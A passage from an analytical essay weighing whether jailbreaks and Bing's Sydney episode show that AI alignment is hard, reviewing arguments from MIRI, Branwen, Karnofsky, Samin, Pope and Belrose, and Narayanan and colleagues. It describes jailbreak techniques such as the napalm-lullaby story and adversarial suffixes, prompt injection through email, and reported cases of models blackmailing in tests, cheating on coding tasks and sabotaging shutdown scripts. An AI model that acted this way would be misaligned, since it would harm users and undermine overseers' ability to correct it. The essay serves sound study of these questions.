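The argument depends mostly on the claim that the model recognises the harm. In a footnote, the author rejects the view that jailbreaks are merely a failure of adversarial robustness, because it doesn't fit models that seem to break the rule knowingly. But the essay gives no experiment to show that they do. A model may call a nerve agent recipe harmful when a user asks for it plainly, yet fail to recognise the same request when it arrives in Zulu inside a data file. One could test this by asking the model, in the same disguise, whether the request is harmful. ChatGPT's performance as Yudkowsky is roughly this kind of evidence, but it is a single anecdote.

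### Objections about deceived models and many personas

Some readers of the essay thought that a model could be jailbroken and still have good values. One cited *Ender's Game*, a novel in which a boy destroys a planet because adults have told him he is playing a simulation. Another replied that jailbreaks mostly don't work by deceiving the model, and compared a jailbroken model to a person who is talked into murder, without threats or rewards, despite knowing that it is wrong.

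A third commenter replied that many jailbreaks do rely on false beliefs. In a well-known early example, the user claimed to miss a dead grandmother who used to sing a recipe for napalm as a lullaby. If the story were true, the user would already know the recipe, so repeating it would comfort them without doing further harm. On this account, the assistant made a reasonable moral decision about a situation that didn't exist. The commenter added that a story which changes the moral calculation can work only on a model doing something like moral calculation, so the success of these jailbreaks is evidence that training did instil some values.

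That is a good reply for jailbreaks that rely on deception, but not for the meaningless suffixes that Zou and colleagues found, which make no false claims. The commenter agreed that both kinds exist. He also observed that a carefully tuned jailbreak usually becomes much less effective when someone paraphrases it. This is a problem for his own account, because a paraphrase keeps the story intact, and a person fooled by the story would normally be fooled by the paraphrase too. Apparently some of the effect he attributes to deception comes from the exact wording. The commenter thought that existing collections of real jailbreaks could show how many depend on deception, but nobody in the discussion had checked.

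The same commenter also argued that it makes no sense to ask whether a language model is aligned. Alignment is a property of an agent, something that prefers some outcomes to others, and a language model can write many different agents. He compared the question to asking whether the human race is left-handed. When a jailbreak gets the model to write a lawless character, that character answers in place of the helpful assistant, which hasn't itself become bad.

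The essay's author replied that people need the whole system to be safe, whichever persona is speaking. In the commenter's framing, alignment by default predicts first that developers can easily train a well-behaved persona, and second that they can easily make it dominant enough to withstand realistic attacks. The author counted jailbreaks as strong evidence against the second prediction and weak evidence against the first, since some jailbreaks work without changing the persona at all. The commenter agreed that the second prediction was mostly false. He added that the assistant persona can slip even without an attack, for example in long emotional conversations with someone whose mental health is fragile.

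The reply seems right about safety, since a nerve agent recipe is just as dangerous whichever persona supplies it. But the objection still changes the diagnosis. If the assistant persona has decent values but the model is easily pushed out of it, the developer needs to make the persona more stable, and there need not be a hidden aim underneath to find and remove.

After rereading a paper by Yotam Wolf and colleagues, the commenter retracted a much stronger claim he had first made on the pessimists' behalf, that the paper proved mathematically that nobody can fix jailbreaks. As he had described it, if a model has any chance of producing some output, a long enough prompt exists that makes the output almost certain. Another reader pointed out that defence can be possible even when a bad input exists. Every encrypted file has a key that opens it, and encryption works because finding the key takes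 too much computation. The commenter later said that the paper's actual result was more complicated. The essay therefore has to rely on the record of successful jailbreaks, which could change.

The author anticipated that developers might eventually stop jailbreaks, but argued in the essay that this would be only weak evidence that alignment is easy, because succeeding after years of trial and error is different from succeeding at the start. This standard is fairer to optimists than it may look, because early chatbots that resisted jailbreaks from the first day would have been strong evidence for alignment by default.

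The essay opens with the fear that a model will pursue a different objective of its own, though its evidence supports a less serious claim. The definition of inner misalignment covers both wrong rules and wrong aims. Jailbreaks are good evidence that models have learned a wrong, or at least unreliable, rule about when to refuse. A jailbroken model hands over the recipe because somebody asked for it, and then it stops, which is why optimists describe a jailbreak as a user taking control. Inferring an independent aim from unreliable refusals requires either further evidence or a theory of what training puts in place of the missing rule.

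### Friendly personas and what lies behind them

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, argues that models learn to fake their assistant personas. Its memo for a general audience, *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*, states that the friendly personas of chatbots "aren't suggestive of underlying friendliness". Developers grow their models through automated training that nobody fully understands, and MIRI believes this training produces complex and disturbing behaviour behind the persona.

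*Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the reasoning by comparing two hypothetical AIs. One deeply wants to be helpful, and the other has stranger drives that happen to coincide with helpfulness under normal conditions. Both will be helpful to most users on most days, so ordinary helpfulness is almost no evidence of which kind we have. To find out, we have to look at edge cases, where the two would behave differently.

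The argument that ordinary helpfulness is no evidence of friendliness is sound, but it also implies that helpfulness is no evidence of alien drives. An edge case is informative only to the extent that a truly helpful AI would have behaved differently. The napalm lullaby is a poor test because a kind but gullible assistant would fail it too. A jailbreak that doesn't rely on a deceptive story is a better test, though failing it could also come from a narrow flaw in how the model processes text.

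MIRI's memo claims that a few words are enough to jailbreak every AI so far, and that people often find the exploit within hours of a model's release. It cites no source for this, though it does for most of its other examples. Several of those examples involve no jailbreak. In one, from 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI told its chatbot Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims as long as they were well substantiated. Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler" and making antisemitic remarks. Musk said he had tried changing the system prompt without success and that the problem was in the underlying model.

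Grok is a better example for MIRI than the jailbreaks are. xAI itself gave the instruction, through the channel that developers normally use, and the resulting persona went well beyond it. This supports the claim that developers have poor control over which persona they get. It doesn't show which persona, if any, is the real one. The memo's claim that models fake the assistant assumes that something else is doing the faking, but a model that can write both the assistant and MechaHitler may not have a true self of either kind.

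*How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* partly objects to this case, though its author shares much of the alarm. Image classifiers remain open to adversarial attack, yet they can be reliable enough for real use, including on images unlike those in their training data. AI systems with strange motives might be safe enough in the same way. The essay still calls it "extremely dangerous" to count on such motives to make a smarter-than-human AI turn down power. Like Alexander, the essay says the required reliability depends on how bad a failure would be, so people who agree about today's chatbots can disagree completely about their successors.

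### Whether anyone would act on a warning

The third argument is that companies might not take the time to use safety training even if it worked well. Microsoft released Sydney despite OpenAI's reported warning, and Mowshowitz thought Branwen was probably right to blame a rush to beat Google. He quoted Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, as saying he was "most excited about starting a new race". Safety researchers had warned for years that competition would lead companies to release systems before they were ready. Mowshowitz thought the release of a search engine had now proved them right, with far lower stakes than there would be with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work.

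One can draw the opposite lesson from the low stakes. A company that is careless with a product that can only embarrass it may still be careful with one that could kill people. Mowshowitz himself suspected that the people behind the release had asked what the worst outcome could be and had correctly expected very little real damage. Sydney shows how companies behave when they believe a failure will do little harm. To extend this to dangerous systems, one has to assume that companies will misjudge the danger or that competition will override their judgement. Both assumptions are plausible, but the Sydney episode doesn't establish either.

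Mowshowitz was unsure whether the episode was good or bad news. He had feared that AI systems would seem to do what people asked until they were too capable to stop. Sydney was frightening enough to get ordinary people's attention while Microsoft could still shut it down. With luck, it would work as a fire alarm, and developers would learn how poorly they understood their own systems. But it might also lead to what he called "doomed precautions", measures that keep later, more useful alarms from going off publicly while the people responsible persuade themselves that all is well.

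Microsoft's limit of five exchanges per conversation fits that description fairly well. It ended conversations before the model had time to misbehave, but it did not change the model itself. Branwen called this sort of truncation a crude hack. The limit did protect users, though, and Microsoft imposed it within ten days of the launch, which is some evidence that public embarrassment can make a large company act quickly.

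Branwen was more pessimistic than Mowshowitz about alarms in general. He took the response to Sydney as a sign that the world won't get the warning shot many people expect, an incident serious enough to make it take AI risk seriously but mild enough to survive. By definition, nothing terrible happens in a warning shot, so anyone who prefers not to worry can call it a minor bug that engineers will soon patch. Calling an incident a warning shot means already accepting that the risk is real, so people who say they will worry once they have seen one haven't said what would convince them.

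Branwen quoted a post by Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, as an example of this attitude. Ng described how his two small children had tried to trick him at hide-and-seek and failed hilariously. This reminded him that most abilities develop slowly, and he was sure that we would see the signs long before AI learned to deceive people on purpose.

Others in the discussion defended the idea of a warning shot. One proposed counting any incident in which only luck prevented deaths. Another thought that a dangerous system must be both misaligned and able to do harm. Since everyone had already seen misalignment, this commenter expected the warning to come when a system first showed that it could do harm. Commenters also cited past disasters, including the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Branwen answered that people pick such examples in retrospect. He noted that Three Mile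 Island killed nobody but caused an enormous backlash, while at least eight more serious nuclear accidents did not cause one.

This answer supports a weaker claim than his original one. Three Mile Island shows that a harmless incident can change how a whole society treats a technology. Branwen's evidence suggests that nobody can predict which incident will have that effect, and that severity is a poor guide. That is a good reason not to rely on a warning shot, but it doesn't show that one will never come. MIRI reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have since voiced support for a coordinated halt to the AI race. Voicing support is much easier for a company than stopping, but we wouldn't expect companies to go even that far if no evidence could ever persuade them.

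Branwen also compared jailbreaks to buffer overflows, an old kind of software flaw. In programming languages such as C, a program can mistakenly write data past the end of the block of memory meant to hold it, and an attacker can use this to run their own instructions on the computer. Engineers had known about these flaws since the 1960s, and a famous 1996 article explained how to exploit them. Many programmers responded by fixing each bug as it appeared, because giving up C would have meant slower programs and learning a new language. Almost three decades later, attackers were still finding new bugs of the same type. Branwen feared that AI developers were in the same kind of denial, patching each jailbreak as a loophole when the method itself was at fault.

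The comparison fits the pattern the 2026 essay describes, in which a new exploit follows each patch. It fits less well in that the programmers were rejecting a known remedy with known drawbacks, while Alexander's contacts had no remedy to reject. It is also less alarming than Branwen intended, since the world has run on software full of memory bugs for decades, at great expense but without collapse. And a memory bug gives an attacker a way into a program that has no aims of its own, so the comparison fits a future full of misuse better than one in which AI systems turn against their makers.

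### Which evidence each argument needs

The competence argument depends on jailbreaks because it requires a case where a company tried hard to prevent something and failed, and Sydney is a doubtful example of trying hard. The 2026 essay depends on jailbreaks even more, specifically those in which a thoroughly trained model recognises a flagrant request as harmful and grants it anyway. Sydney can't support the essay's argument, because nobody outside the two companies knows what Sydney's training rewarded. Branwen's comparison with memory bugs also depends on jailbreaks continuing to appear after each patch.

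The argument from race pressure depends on the Sydney episode rather than on jailbreaks. Even if developers found a way to stop every jailbreak, Microsoft would still have released a chatbot that its partner had reportedly said was not ready.

Three of the pessimists' claims do not depend on jailbreaks or the Sydney episode. Branwen's doubts about warning shots concern how people respond to incidents of any kind. MIRI could still support its case about friendly personas with Grok and with laboratory tests in which models blackmailed officials or cheated. Alexander worried that a capable system could behave well until its training ended, a prediction about future models that no chatbot of 2022 or 2023 could have confirmed or refuted.

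## Why some who fear AI takeover give these episodes little weight

Some of the people who most fear an AI takeover think that jailbreaks and Sydney add little to their case. They use "takeover" to mean that an AI system more capable than people pursues its own aims and nobody can stop it. Sydney arguing with a user about the date was very different from that.

### Karnofsky's "yes and no"

In February 2023, Holden Karnofsky asked in *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk?* whether Bing's threats were the first signs of the dangers he had been writing about. His tentative answer was "yes and no". He had no access to Bing and was relying on tweets and articles.

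His reasons for "no" were mostly about how Microsoft had probably trained the chatbot. The danger he had described arises when developers train a system by ambitious trial and error and it develops goals of its own. He thought Bing was more likely to be acting out a kind of story it had seen before, though he added that this could be dangerous too. He also thought Branwen could be right that Bing had simply received less of the training that makes chatbots polite, in which case the fault might be easy to fix. Bing also came nowhere near posing a risk of global catastrophe.

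He answered "yes" because nobody could clearly explain what Bing was doing. A company trains a network that may turn out polite or hostile, or both depending on how people talk to it, and everyone then has to speculate about why. "You just don't know what you just made," he wrote. He guessed that systems built this way would eventually be powerful enough to defeat humanity if they turned against it, and that companies might rush to release them because of competition.

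This ignorance was partly due to Microsoft not having published how it trained Bing. But Microsoft's chief technology officer couldn't explain why Bing had declared its love to Roose either, so publishing the details would not have explained everything. Karnofsky's point holds whichever explanation of Sydney is right, because it is about what developers understand.

Karnofsky expected Bing to act less weird over time. He wrote that changing an AI's behaviour is straightforward, but that this might not be enough and might even provide false reassurance. He worried that a company might take the quick improvement as proof that it understood its system. His view is compatible with Alexander's complaint that OpenAI could not control its chatbot, because a developer can quickly remove most bad behaviour and still be unable to remove all of it.

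### Samin's reply to the optimists

In an essay, Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose mentioned that some people cite jailbreaks as evidence that AIs are hard to control. Pope and Belrose put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1%, according to *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. Mikhail Samin (2023) replied in *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* that the jailbreak argument was "not an argument of the x-risk community", meaning the people who worry about existential risks such as extinction.

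Samin was concerned with systems powerful enough either to solve the alignment problem completely or to kill everyone. He expected developers to have little trouble shaping the behaviour of AIs below roughly human ability. But he thought that only a superhuman system could oversee another superhuman system, and that nobody knew how to make the first overseer safe. He said he had already predicted that today's weaker AIs could oversee one another without killing everyone, so when they did, he learned little about whether they could oversee superhuman ones.

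Samin's reasoning starts from the fact that training measures only the score. If training produces an agent that understands how it is scored but has a goal unrelated to people, the agent will try to score well because doing so serves that goal. Further training will then improve its scores without changing its goal. Samin also doubted that a weaker model's decent habits would carry over as training built more general abilities, since a smarter system can get the same high score with many different goals. On this view, whether a chatbot always resists jailbreaks or always gives in to them provides little reason to become more or less worried about AI takeover.

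This argument depends on a gap between weaker and stronger systems, which some of Samin's readers questioned. One suggested that researchers could use an AI that is superhuman only at proving theorems to settle mathematical questions within alignment, much as a mathematician proves easier lemmas on the way to a hard theorem. Samin answered that such a tool would help only as much as extra mathematicians would, and that an AI able to contribute the hardest kind of thinking would already be dangerous. Another reader called this a very strong claim with no evidence, and pointed out that checking work is often quicker than producing it. If weaker systems can help align stronger ones, the reliability of the weaker systems matters a good deal, and so do jailbreaks.

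Samin also set aside misuse, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. A jailbreak matters there whatever the model's aims are.

Samin's remark was already too sweeping as a description of what people who fear extinction argue. Alexander had used ChatGPT's jailbreaks a year earlier to argue that companies could not control their systems. MIRI's memo and the 2026 essay on inner misalignment have since used jailbreaks as evidence too. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) write in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that an online appendix to Yudkowsky and Soares's book treats the strange behaviour of jailbroken models as a reasonable proxy for how a smarter AI might act in an unfamiliar environment. Samin and these other pessimists largely agree about where AI is heading but disagree about whether a jailbreak is evidence of it.

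### How much an observation should count

Probability theory has a rule for settling how much an observation should count. It supports one view over another only as far as the first view made it more likely. Write H for "alignment is hard", E for "alignment is easy" and O for the observation:

P(H | O) / P(E | O) = P(H) / P(E) × P(O | H) / P(O | E)

The left side gives the odds between the two views after the observation. The right side multiplies the earlier odds by the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the observation was under each view.

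Suppose someone starts out undecided, at 50% for each view. The numbers below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

| Observation | Chance if alignment is hard | Chance if alignment is easy | Belief in "hard" if it occurs | Belief in "hard" if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People jailbreak chatbots | 90% | 80% | 53% | 33% |
| A more telling failure | 40% | 10% | 80% | 40% |

In the first row, the likelihood ratio is 90 to 80, so belief in "hard" rises only to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.40), or about 53%. Jailbreaks are very likely if alignment is hard, but nearly as likely if it is easy. The failure in the second row probably wouldn't happen even if alignment were hard, but it raises belief in "hard" to 80% because it is four times as likely if alignment is hard as if it is easy. A thoroughly trained chatbot that turned on its users without provocation might be an observation of this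 kind, so it matters a great deal how Microsoft trained Sydney.

Applying the first row again for every new jailbreak would be a mistake. Ten independent observations with that ratio would raise belief to about 76%, but jailbreaks are not independent. Once we know that one trick works on a chatbot, both views lead us to expect that others will work too.

Samin's position implies that the two chances in the first row are almost equal. The 2026 essay on inner misalignment implies a much lower figure for the optimists, since it argues that a simple rule with abundant training data should have been easy to learn. If jailbreaks had only a 30% chance on the optimistic view, they would move an undecided person to 75% confidence in the pessimistic view. So the two pessimists can agree about how likely jailbreaks were on their own view and still disagree about how strongly jailbreaks support it. One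 argument for the higher figure is that image classifiers had been open to adversarial attack for about a decade, so someone could expect language models to share the weakness while thinking that the models' values would turn out fine.

### The charge of unfalsifiability

The last column of the table is a problem for anyone who counts failures as evidence that alignment is hard but treats successes as irrelevant. If seeing a failure would make us more confident that alignment is hard, not seeing one must make us less confident.

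Barnett and colleagues, who run the AI company Mechanize, accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of breaking this rule. They ask for a theory that makes testable predictions about earlier systems, not for an actual hostile superintelligence as proof, and they call a theory that covers only future superintelligence "functionally unfalsifiable". In November 2025 they wrote that millions of people use AIs every day in situations the training data never covered, yet we rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that friendly behaviour is weak evidence about an AI that developers trained to seem friendly. But they also list six kinds of bad behaviour, including blackmail in tests and cheating on coding tasks, as just what their theory predicts.

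Barnett and colleagues compare suspecting a well-behaved AI of hidden hostility to suspecting a coworker who brings in homemade cookies. The cookies could be part of a plot to poison the office, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence. The comparison leaves out that we already know almost everyone who brings in cookies is being kind, and that no one selected the coworker from a huge range of possible minds for looking generous. It works better against someone who claims to know that the AI is hostile than against someone who says we can't tell.

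Giving a failure more weight than a success can be justified. Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot has a 1% chance of a serious failure on any given day if alignment is hard, and a 0.1% chance if it is easy. One failure then favours "hard" by ten to one, while one uneventful day favours "easy" only very slightly, by 99.9 to 99. But uneventful days are common, and if the days are independent, about 254 of them cancel out one failure. We therefore can't tell from a list of alarming incidents whether alignment is hard without also knowing how often nothing went wrong. Barnett and colleagues are right to insist on including the ordinary days, though they give no count that would show which hypothesis the evidence favours.

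A commenter on MIRI's online material for the book made the charge more specific. He wrote that pessimists say their principles predicted it when an AI is hard to steer, but say those principles were only ever about superintelligence when someone finds a mundane cause and an easy fix. One of his examples was an experiment in which models sabotaged a script that was supposed to shut them down. The experimenters linked the result to a prediction from 2008. Another researcher then told the models that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing their task, and they stopped resisting. A second commenter objected that this was too simple, since models had sometimes resisted even after explicit instructions. That dispute was still open, but the first commenter's complaint about the reasoning doesn't depend on it. Anyone who becomes more confident in their view because of such a result has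 to become somewhat less confident again if the models turn out to have been confused.

### What the pessimists reply

A common reply is that the theory of AI takeover concerns systems that can plan, deceive and act in the world at least as well as people can, not chatbots. Some pessimists doubt that language models of the current kind belong in that class. One compared treating these episodes as evidence against the theory to treating a surprising chess move as evidence against a theory of good moves in Go.

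The view that today's chatbots provide little evidence about superintelligence is consistent, but anyone who holds it can't use jailbreaks or Sydney in the case for doom. Samin accepts this, but MIRI doesn't, so MIRI has to explain why a jailbroken chatbot is evidence about superintelligence when a helpful one is not.

Others reply that the problem of falsifiability applies equally to optimists, because two views that predict the same things until very powerful AI arrives can't be tested against each other before then. Pessimists did make risky predictions in disputes with other opponents, such as people who thought that human-level AI would not come in their lifetimes. The failures in laboratory tests also count against the belief that an AI "just can't do that", which one defender of MIRI thought was widespread among the public. Evidence can refute that belief while barely changing the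 argument with a well-informed optimist.

Some optimists say their views and the pessimists' do make different predictions about present systems. In one discussion, a pessimist told an optimist that he expected AI to look great until it exploded, and that their two views probably agreed about the short term. The optimist disagreed. He argued that if human goals were as hard to specify as pessimists used to say, it should have been very hard to get GPT-4 to help people in the way they intended. The pessimist's expectation is still a real prediction, since a run of obvious disasters would have contradicted it. But it doesn't support his view over that of an optimist who also expected AI to look great, and it is hard to reconcile with treating jailbreaks as confirmation.

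### Predictions made before and after the events

The clearest successful prediction in this story was narrow. Carlini and colleagues made a conjecture about better attacks on text, and Zou and colleagues bore it out within weeks. It concerned adversarial robustness, and someone optimistic about AI's aims could have made it too. Safety researchers had also warned about competition well before Microsoft rushed out Bing Chat.

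The explanations of Sydney came after the episode. In *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, Hubinger wrote that the conversations surprised him and were worse than the ChatGPT jailbreaks he had seen. He cited an Anthropic study that predated the episode, but he connected the two only after Sydney made the news. His hypothesis may still be right, but it can't be credited with predicting Sydney. Much the same is true of the 2026 essay on inner misalignment, whose author was also surprised by the extent of the failures.

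Karnofsky wrote beforehand that Bing would become less weird, but almost everyone would have agreed with him. Samin says he predicted that weak systems could oversee other weak systems, but he does not cite the prediction.

An older article on alignment, which the commenter on MIRI's material attributed to Yudkowsky, came closer to making a testable prediction. It said that an AI would by default start thinking about how to avoid being shut down once it understood that it was an AI, running on a computer, among programmers whose behaviour it could model. The commenter thought that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025, already understood this much, and he invited anyone to predict that it would try to hack the company to avoid retirement. Another commenter replied that a sensible model would not try something it lacked the skill to do. This is a fair reply, because the article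 predicted only that the AI would think about avoiding shutdown. But that prediction can be checked only by looking at the model's reasoning, and a model that understood its situation well enough might not write such thoughts down.

In a discussion after GPT-4 appeared, an optimist asked for a forecast of when RLHF would break down and said that "at superintelligence" would be too vague. A pessimist answered that he expected it to happen in opaque systems that were highly aware of their situation and highly agentic, meaning that they pursue goals over many steps on their own. He thought such systems would be too clever to behave like bad chatbots that take requests too literally. He gave no date and no threshold for either property, but the systems he described were unlike the chatbots of 2022 and 2023.

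## The optimists' case that jailbreaks are misuse and not misalignment

There are two arguments for treating jailbreaks as a problem of misuse, and people often cite one in support of the other. Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose argue that a jailbreak is a person successfully steering a model, so jailbreaks are a sign that models are easy to steer. Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Seth Lazar argue that safety training protects ordinary users from accidents and was never going to stop a determined attacker. Of the five, only Pope and Belrose are optimistic about alignment.

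### Jailbreaks as a method of control

Pope and Belrose published "AI is easy to control" in November 2023. They argued that it makes no sense to cite jailbreaks as evidence that AIs are hard to control, because "jailbreaks are themselves an AI control method".

Pope explained the reasoning in his own essay. A developer trains a model not to insult people, users who want insults write prompts that produce them, and each side keeps responding to the other. One well-known persona jailbreak had reached its eleventh version by then. Pope wrote that the model typically obeys whichever technique someone applied last. He compared concluding that AIs are hard to control with watching a game of ping-pong and deciding that the balls have an intrinsic tendency to reverse direction.

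This argument is a reasonable reply to anyone who sees a hidden aim behind every jailbreak. A system determined to pursue its own goal would presumably be harder to redirect than a chatbot that changes its behavior whenever somebody rewords a request.

The claim that the last technique wins is less convincing. The developer trains the model before releasing it, so the user always goes last. If the claim were generally true, safety training would achieve nothing, but the commercial chatbots that Zou and colleagues tested refused nearly all plain requests for forbidden content. Training usually outweighs a later request, and jailbreaks are the exceptions. Developers therefore have more control than the ping-pong comparison suggests, though less than they want.

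### Why Pope and Belrose expect control to last

The essay's optimism rests mainly on other reasons, which Steven Byrnes (2023) quotes at length in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. Developers can read every number inside a neural network and adjust the network directly, which nobody can do with a human brain. They control everything the model sees, and they can run an experiment, reset the model's memory, and run it again with one thing changed. Pope and Belrose argue that if an AI were secretly planning to kill someone, training would tend to dismantle the circuitry behind the plan and put it to better use. They also expect each generation of controllable AIs to help control the next.

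The same access helps attackers, as it helped Zou and colleagues find their suffixes. Anyone with a copy of a model can study and steer it much as its developer can, so the fact that a model is easy to control doesn't determine who will control it.

Byrnes agreed that developers can inspect and adjust everything, but pointed out that this is different from understanding it. If a language model answers "apple" when one might expect "banana", finding a satisfying explanation could take decades. By contrast, aircraft designers can usually explain quickly why a plane pitches to the left.

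Byrnes also doubted that the experiments would remain repeatable. Today's language models do not change their weights, the numbers set in training, while they think about a problem. Byrnes expects the most powerful future systems to learn continuously, as people do. Even reading the morning newspaper would change such a system slightly, so earlier test results might no longer apply. Belrose replied that researchers could let the system learn in various environments and watch what happened. That would address small changes like the one from reading a newspaper, but Byrnes was more worried about values changing over years of work.

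Nate Soares objected to relying on trial and error. In *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, he wrote that "you die if you get it wrong", and so can't retrain the system and try again. This objection applies to an AI capable of killing everyone. But Pope and Belrose were right that developers could retrain the chatbots of 2023 after a failure, and OpenAI had been doing so with ChatGPT since its release.

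Pope had made another argument, in a reply to Yudkowsky, that bears more directly on jailbreaks. He wrote that good values cannot require perfect adversarial robustness, because people don't have it either. Extreme pain, hunger or exhaustion could make almost anyone act badly, but we don't conclude that everyone has bad values. Pope thought we should ask whether a system seeks out or avoids the inputs that would corrupt it. ChatGPT did not steer ordinary conversations towards jailbreaks, and it said it disapproved of them when he asked. He also gave GPT-4 an invented hospital scenario in which it could protect itself from adversarial inputs by switching off cameras. In a fifth of its answers, GPT-4 said it couldn't control the cameras, and in about half of the rest it switched them off.

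These answers are weak evidence of a preference, since fine-tuning had taught both models what an assistant should say about misuse. Jailbreaks kept working on ChatGPT even though its answers expressed disapproval of them.

Pope's point about adversaries is stronger. A security measure that stops 99% of new attacks soon stops almost none, because attackers adapt to it. He argued that a training method that gives an AI good values 99% of the time is close to a solution, because nobody is searching for the remaining 1%. Jailbreaks tend to blur the difference between making a chatbot's refusals withstand millions of people looking for ways around them and giving it values that might only have to hold up in ordinary situations.

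One commenter argued that an AI agent could itself become the adversary. An agent with a long-term goal would sometimes find that its restrictions got in the way, and would then have a reason to look for ways around them. If developers patched every case they noticed, they would be selecting for agents that hid their attempts. Pope had already acknowledged that a badly misaligned AI would be this kind of adversary, but he thought such an AI would appear only after alignment had failed, so developers should try to avoid creating one.

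### Whose control?

In a comment on Byrnes's post, the researcher Sam Marks wrote that he did not really understand the argument about jailbreaks. He argued that the developer wanted a model that would never say racist things, whatever anyone typed, and had failed at alignment because only a little pressure made the model say them. Marks agreed that the attacker had succeeded, but he attributed this partly to tendencies left over from the base model, and he counted removing them as part of alignment.

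Another commenter answered that humans are still in control of the model because a human has to carry out the jailbreak. For a better explanation, the commenter referred Marks to the essay by Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar, but that essay makes a different argument.

Another reply was that the jailbreaker could itself be an AI. During training, a model might find answers that exploit flaws in the reward model to get a high score. Outside training, an AI agent might jailbreak another model to achieve its goal. In the second case, the jailbroken model fails just as it would with a human attacker, but the attacker is a misaligned AI. Resistance to jailbreaks would then help contain misaligned systems, even if jailbreaks are poor evidence that such systems exist.

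Marks and his critics disagree less than they seem to, because they mean control by different people. Marks asked whether a developer can decide in advance what a model will do for everyone who uses it, and a jailbreak shows that the developer can't. Pope and Belrose asked whether AIs do what some human wants, and a jailbroken chatbot does. MIRI specifies in its memo's title that developers have very limited control, so an example of users taking control doesn't rebut the memo. Nor does it rebut Samin, who doesn't rely on jailbreaks.

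It helps to ask who gets what they want:

| Case | The developer | The person typing | Anyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | Yes | Yes | – |
| Jailbreak | No | Yes | – |
| Prompt injection | No | No | The stranger who planted the instructions |
| AI agent jailbreaks another model for its own ends | No | No | Only the agent |
| Sydney's quarrel about the date | No | No | Nobody |

Pope and Belrose's argument applies to the jailbreak, and it can be stretched to cover prompt injection, where a person is also steering the model. It does not apply to the last two cases, which matter most to people worried about misalignment.

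### Accidents and adversaries

In December 2023, Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar published *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones*, a response to people who saw the brittleness of RLHF as a reason for drastic steps such as pausing AI development. They used "model alignment" to mean RLHF, supervised fine-tuning and carefully written system prompts, excluding filters that use a separate model.

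The first argument is that model alignment has largely stopped chatbots from producing toxic text for people who didn't ask for it. GPT-3 could already write homework essays, but a company could hardly have offered it to the public before 2021, because even a harmless opening line about two Muslims could prompt it to repeat stereotypes. Meta released its Galactica model a couple of weeks before ChatGPT and withdrew it within days because it tended to produce biased nonsense. ChatGPT, by contrast, became a huge commercial success. People could still jailbreak it, but nobody does that by accident, and the three authors thought it silly to blame a developer when a chatbot insults a user who has tricked it into doing so.

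Galactica came from another company, so it shows little about what RLHF achieved. GPT-3 is a better comparison because ChatGPT descends from the same series. Narayanan and colleagues also qualified the claim themselves, writing that RLHF is hard to do well, that some aligned chatbots have caused harm anyway, and that technical fixes alone probably won't prevent accidents with autonomous agents.

Their second claim is that alignment is pointless against anyone who can write code or has even a small budget. A government can train its own model. A scammer or terrorist group can pay someone to fine-tune the safety training out of an open model, and people had already published models altered this way. Research suggested that customers could do the same to closed models through the developers' own fine-tuning services. Even a worldwide ban on new open models would leave the existing ones available,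 and Narayanan and colleagues thought those were good enough for disinformation and scams. They concluded that society has to prepare for unaligned models and defend the places where attackers would use them, such as social media and software with security holes.

This argument works best for harms that need only a mediocre model. A scammer who can't jailbreak the best chatbot will use a worse one and lose very little. But if an attack requires the most capable models and those models are closed, an attacker without a government's resources has to get past the developer's safeguards, and a jailbreak provides a capability they can't easily buy elsewhere. The essay's examples mostly involve the first kind of harm, so its claim is too strong as a general rule.

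The third claim concerns casual adversaries, such as a teenager who wants to generate dozens of abusive messages that seem to come from different people. Such a person uses a finished product rather than installing and modifying an open model, so the company that runs the product can add other defences. It can withhold settings that weaken the safety training, scan for meaningless strings like those of Zou and colleagues, and suspend accounts. None of these defences has to be perfect, and alignment makes them more effective by forcing the teenager to do something more conspicuous. However, gibberish is easier to scan for than jailbreaks in ordinary prose.

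### Content moderation, software security and prompt injection

Narayanan and colleagues thought the alarm about jailbreaks came from comparing alignment to software security, where one failure can be catastrophic and irreversible. For a chatbot that only writes text, they preferred a comparison with content moderation on social media. Moderators constantly miss things, and most single misses do little harm, although the harm can add up. Moderators also tend to react only after a new kind of abuse has spread. An aligned model can sometimes recognise a harmful request that its developer never thought of, which is a considerable improvement on moderation. When the model fails, the company can search its logs and block the offending users.

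The optimists made an exception for prompt injection. Google had connected its chatbot Bard to people's documents and email, so an attacker might be able to steal someone's private data just by sending them a message with instructions for the model.

Here the user has done nothing wrong and may not notice the attack. Blocking the user would make no sense, and finding the theft in the logs afterwards doesn't recover the data. Narayanan and colleagues agreed that software security was the right comparison for such products, and called it "extremely dubious" to rely mainly on alignment to protect them. They expected the comparison with content moderation to become less appropriate as AI systems gained autonomy. The exception covered a few new products in 2023 and much more by 2025, because people were by then using coding agents that edited files and ran programs.

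Their essay is therefore reassuring only about chatbots that write text. On catastrophic risks, they advise readers "not to put any stock in model alignment" without a fundamental breakthrough in technique. Many pessimists would agree with that advice but disagree about what to do next, since Narayanan and colleagues want defences other than alignment and regard the hand-wringing over alignment as misguided.

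In a footnote, the optimists explain why they are not more worried about AI takeover. They see no reason to expect a rogue AI to be more capable than people who use AI to do harm. They argue that society will have to prepare for those people first, and that alignment won't stop them, so it hardly matters whether alignment would stop a rogue AI. But defences against outsiders, such as a terrorist group trying to break into a company's network, may not work against a misaligned model that the company already runs on its own computers and trusts with its own code.

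### Where Sydney fits

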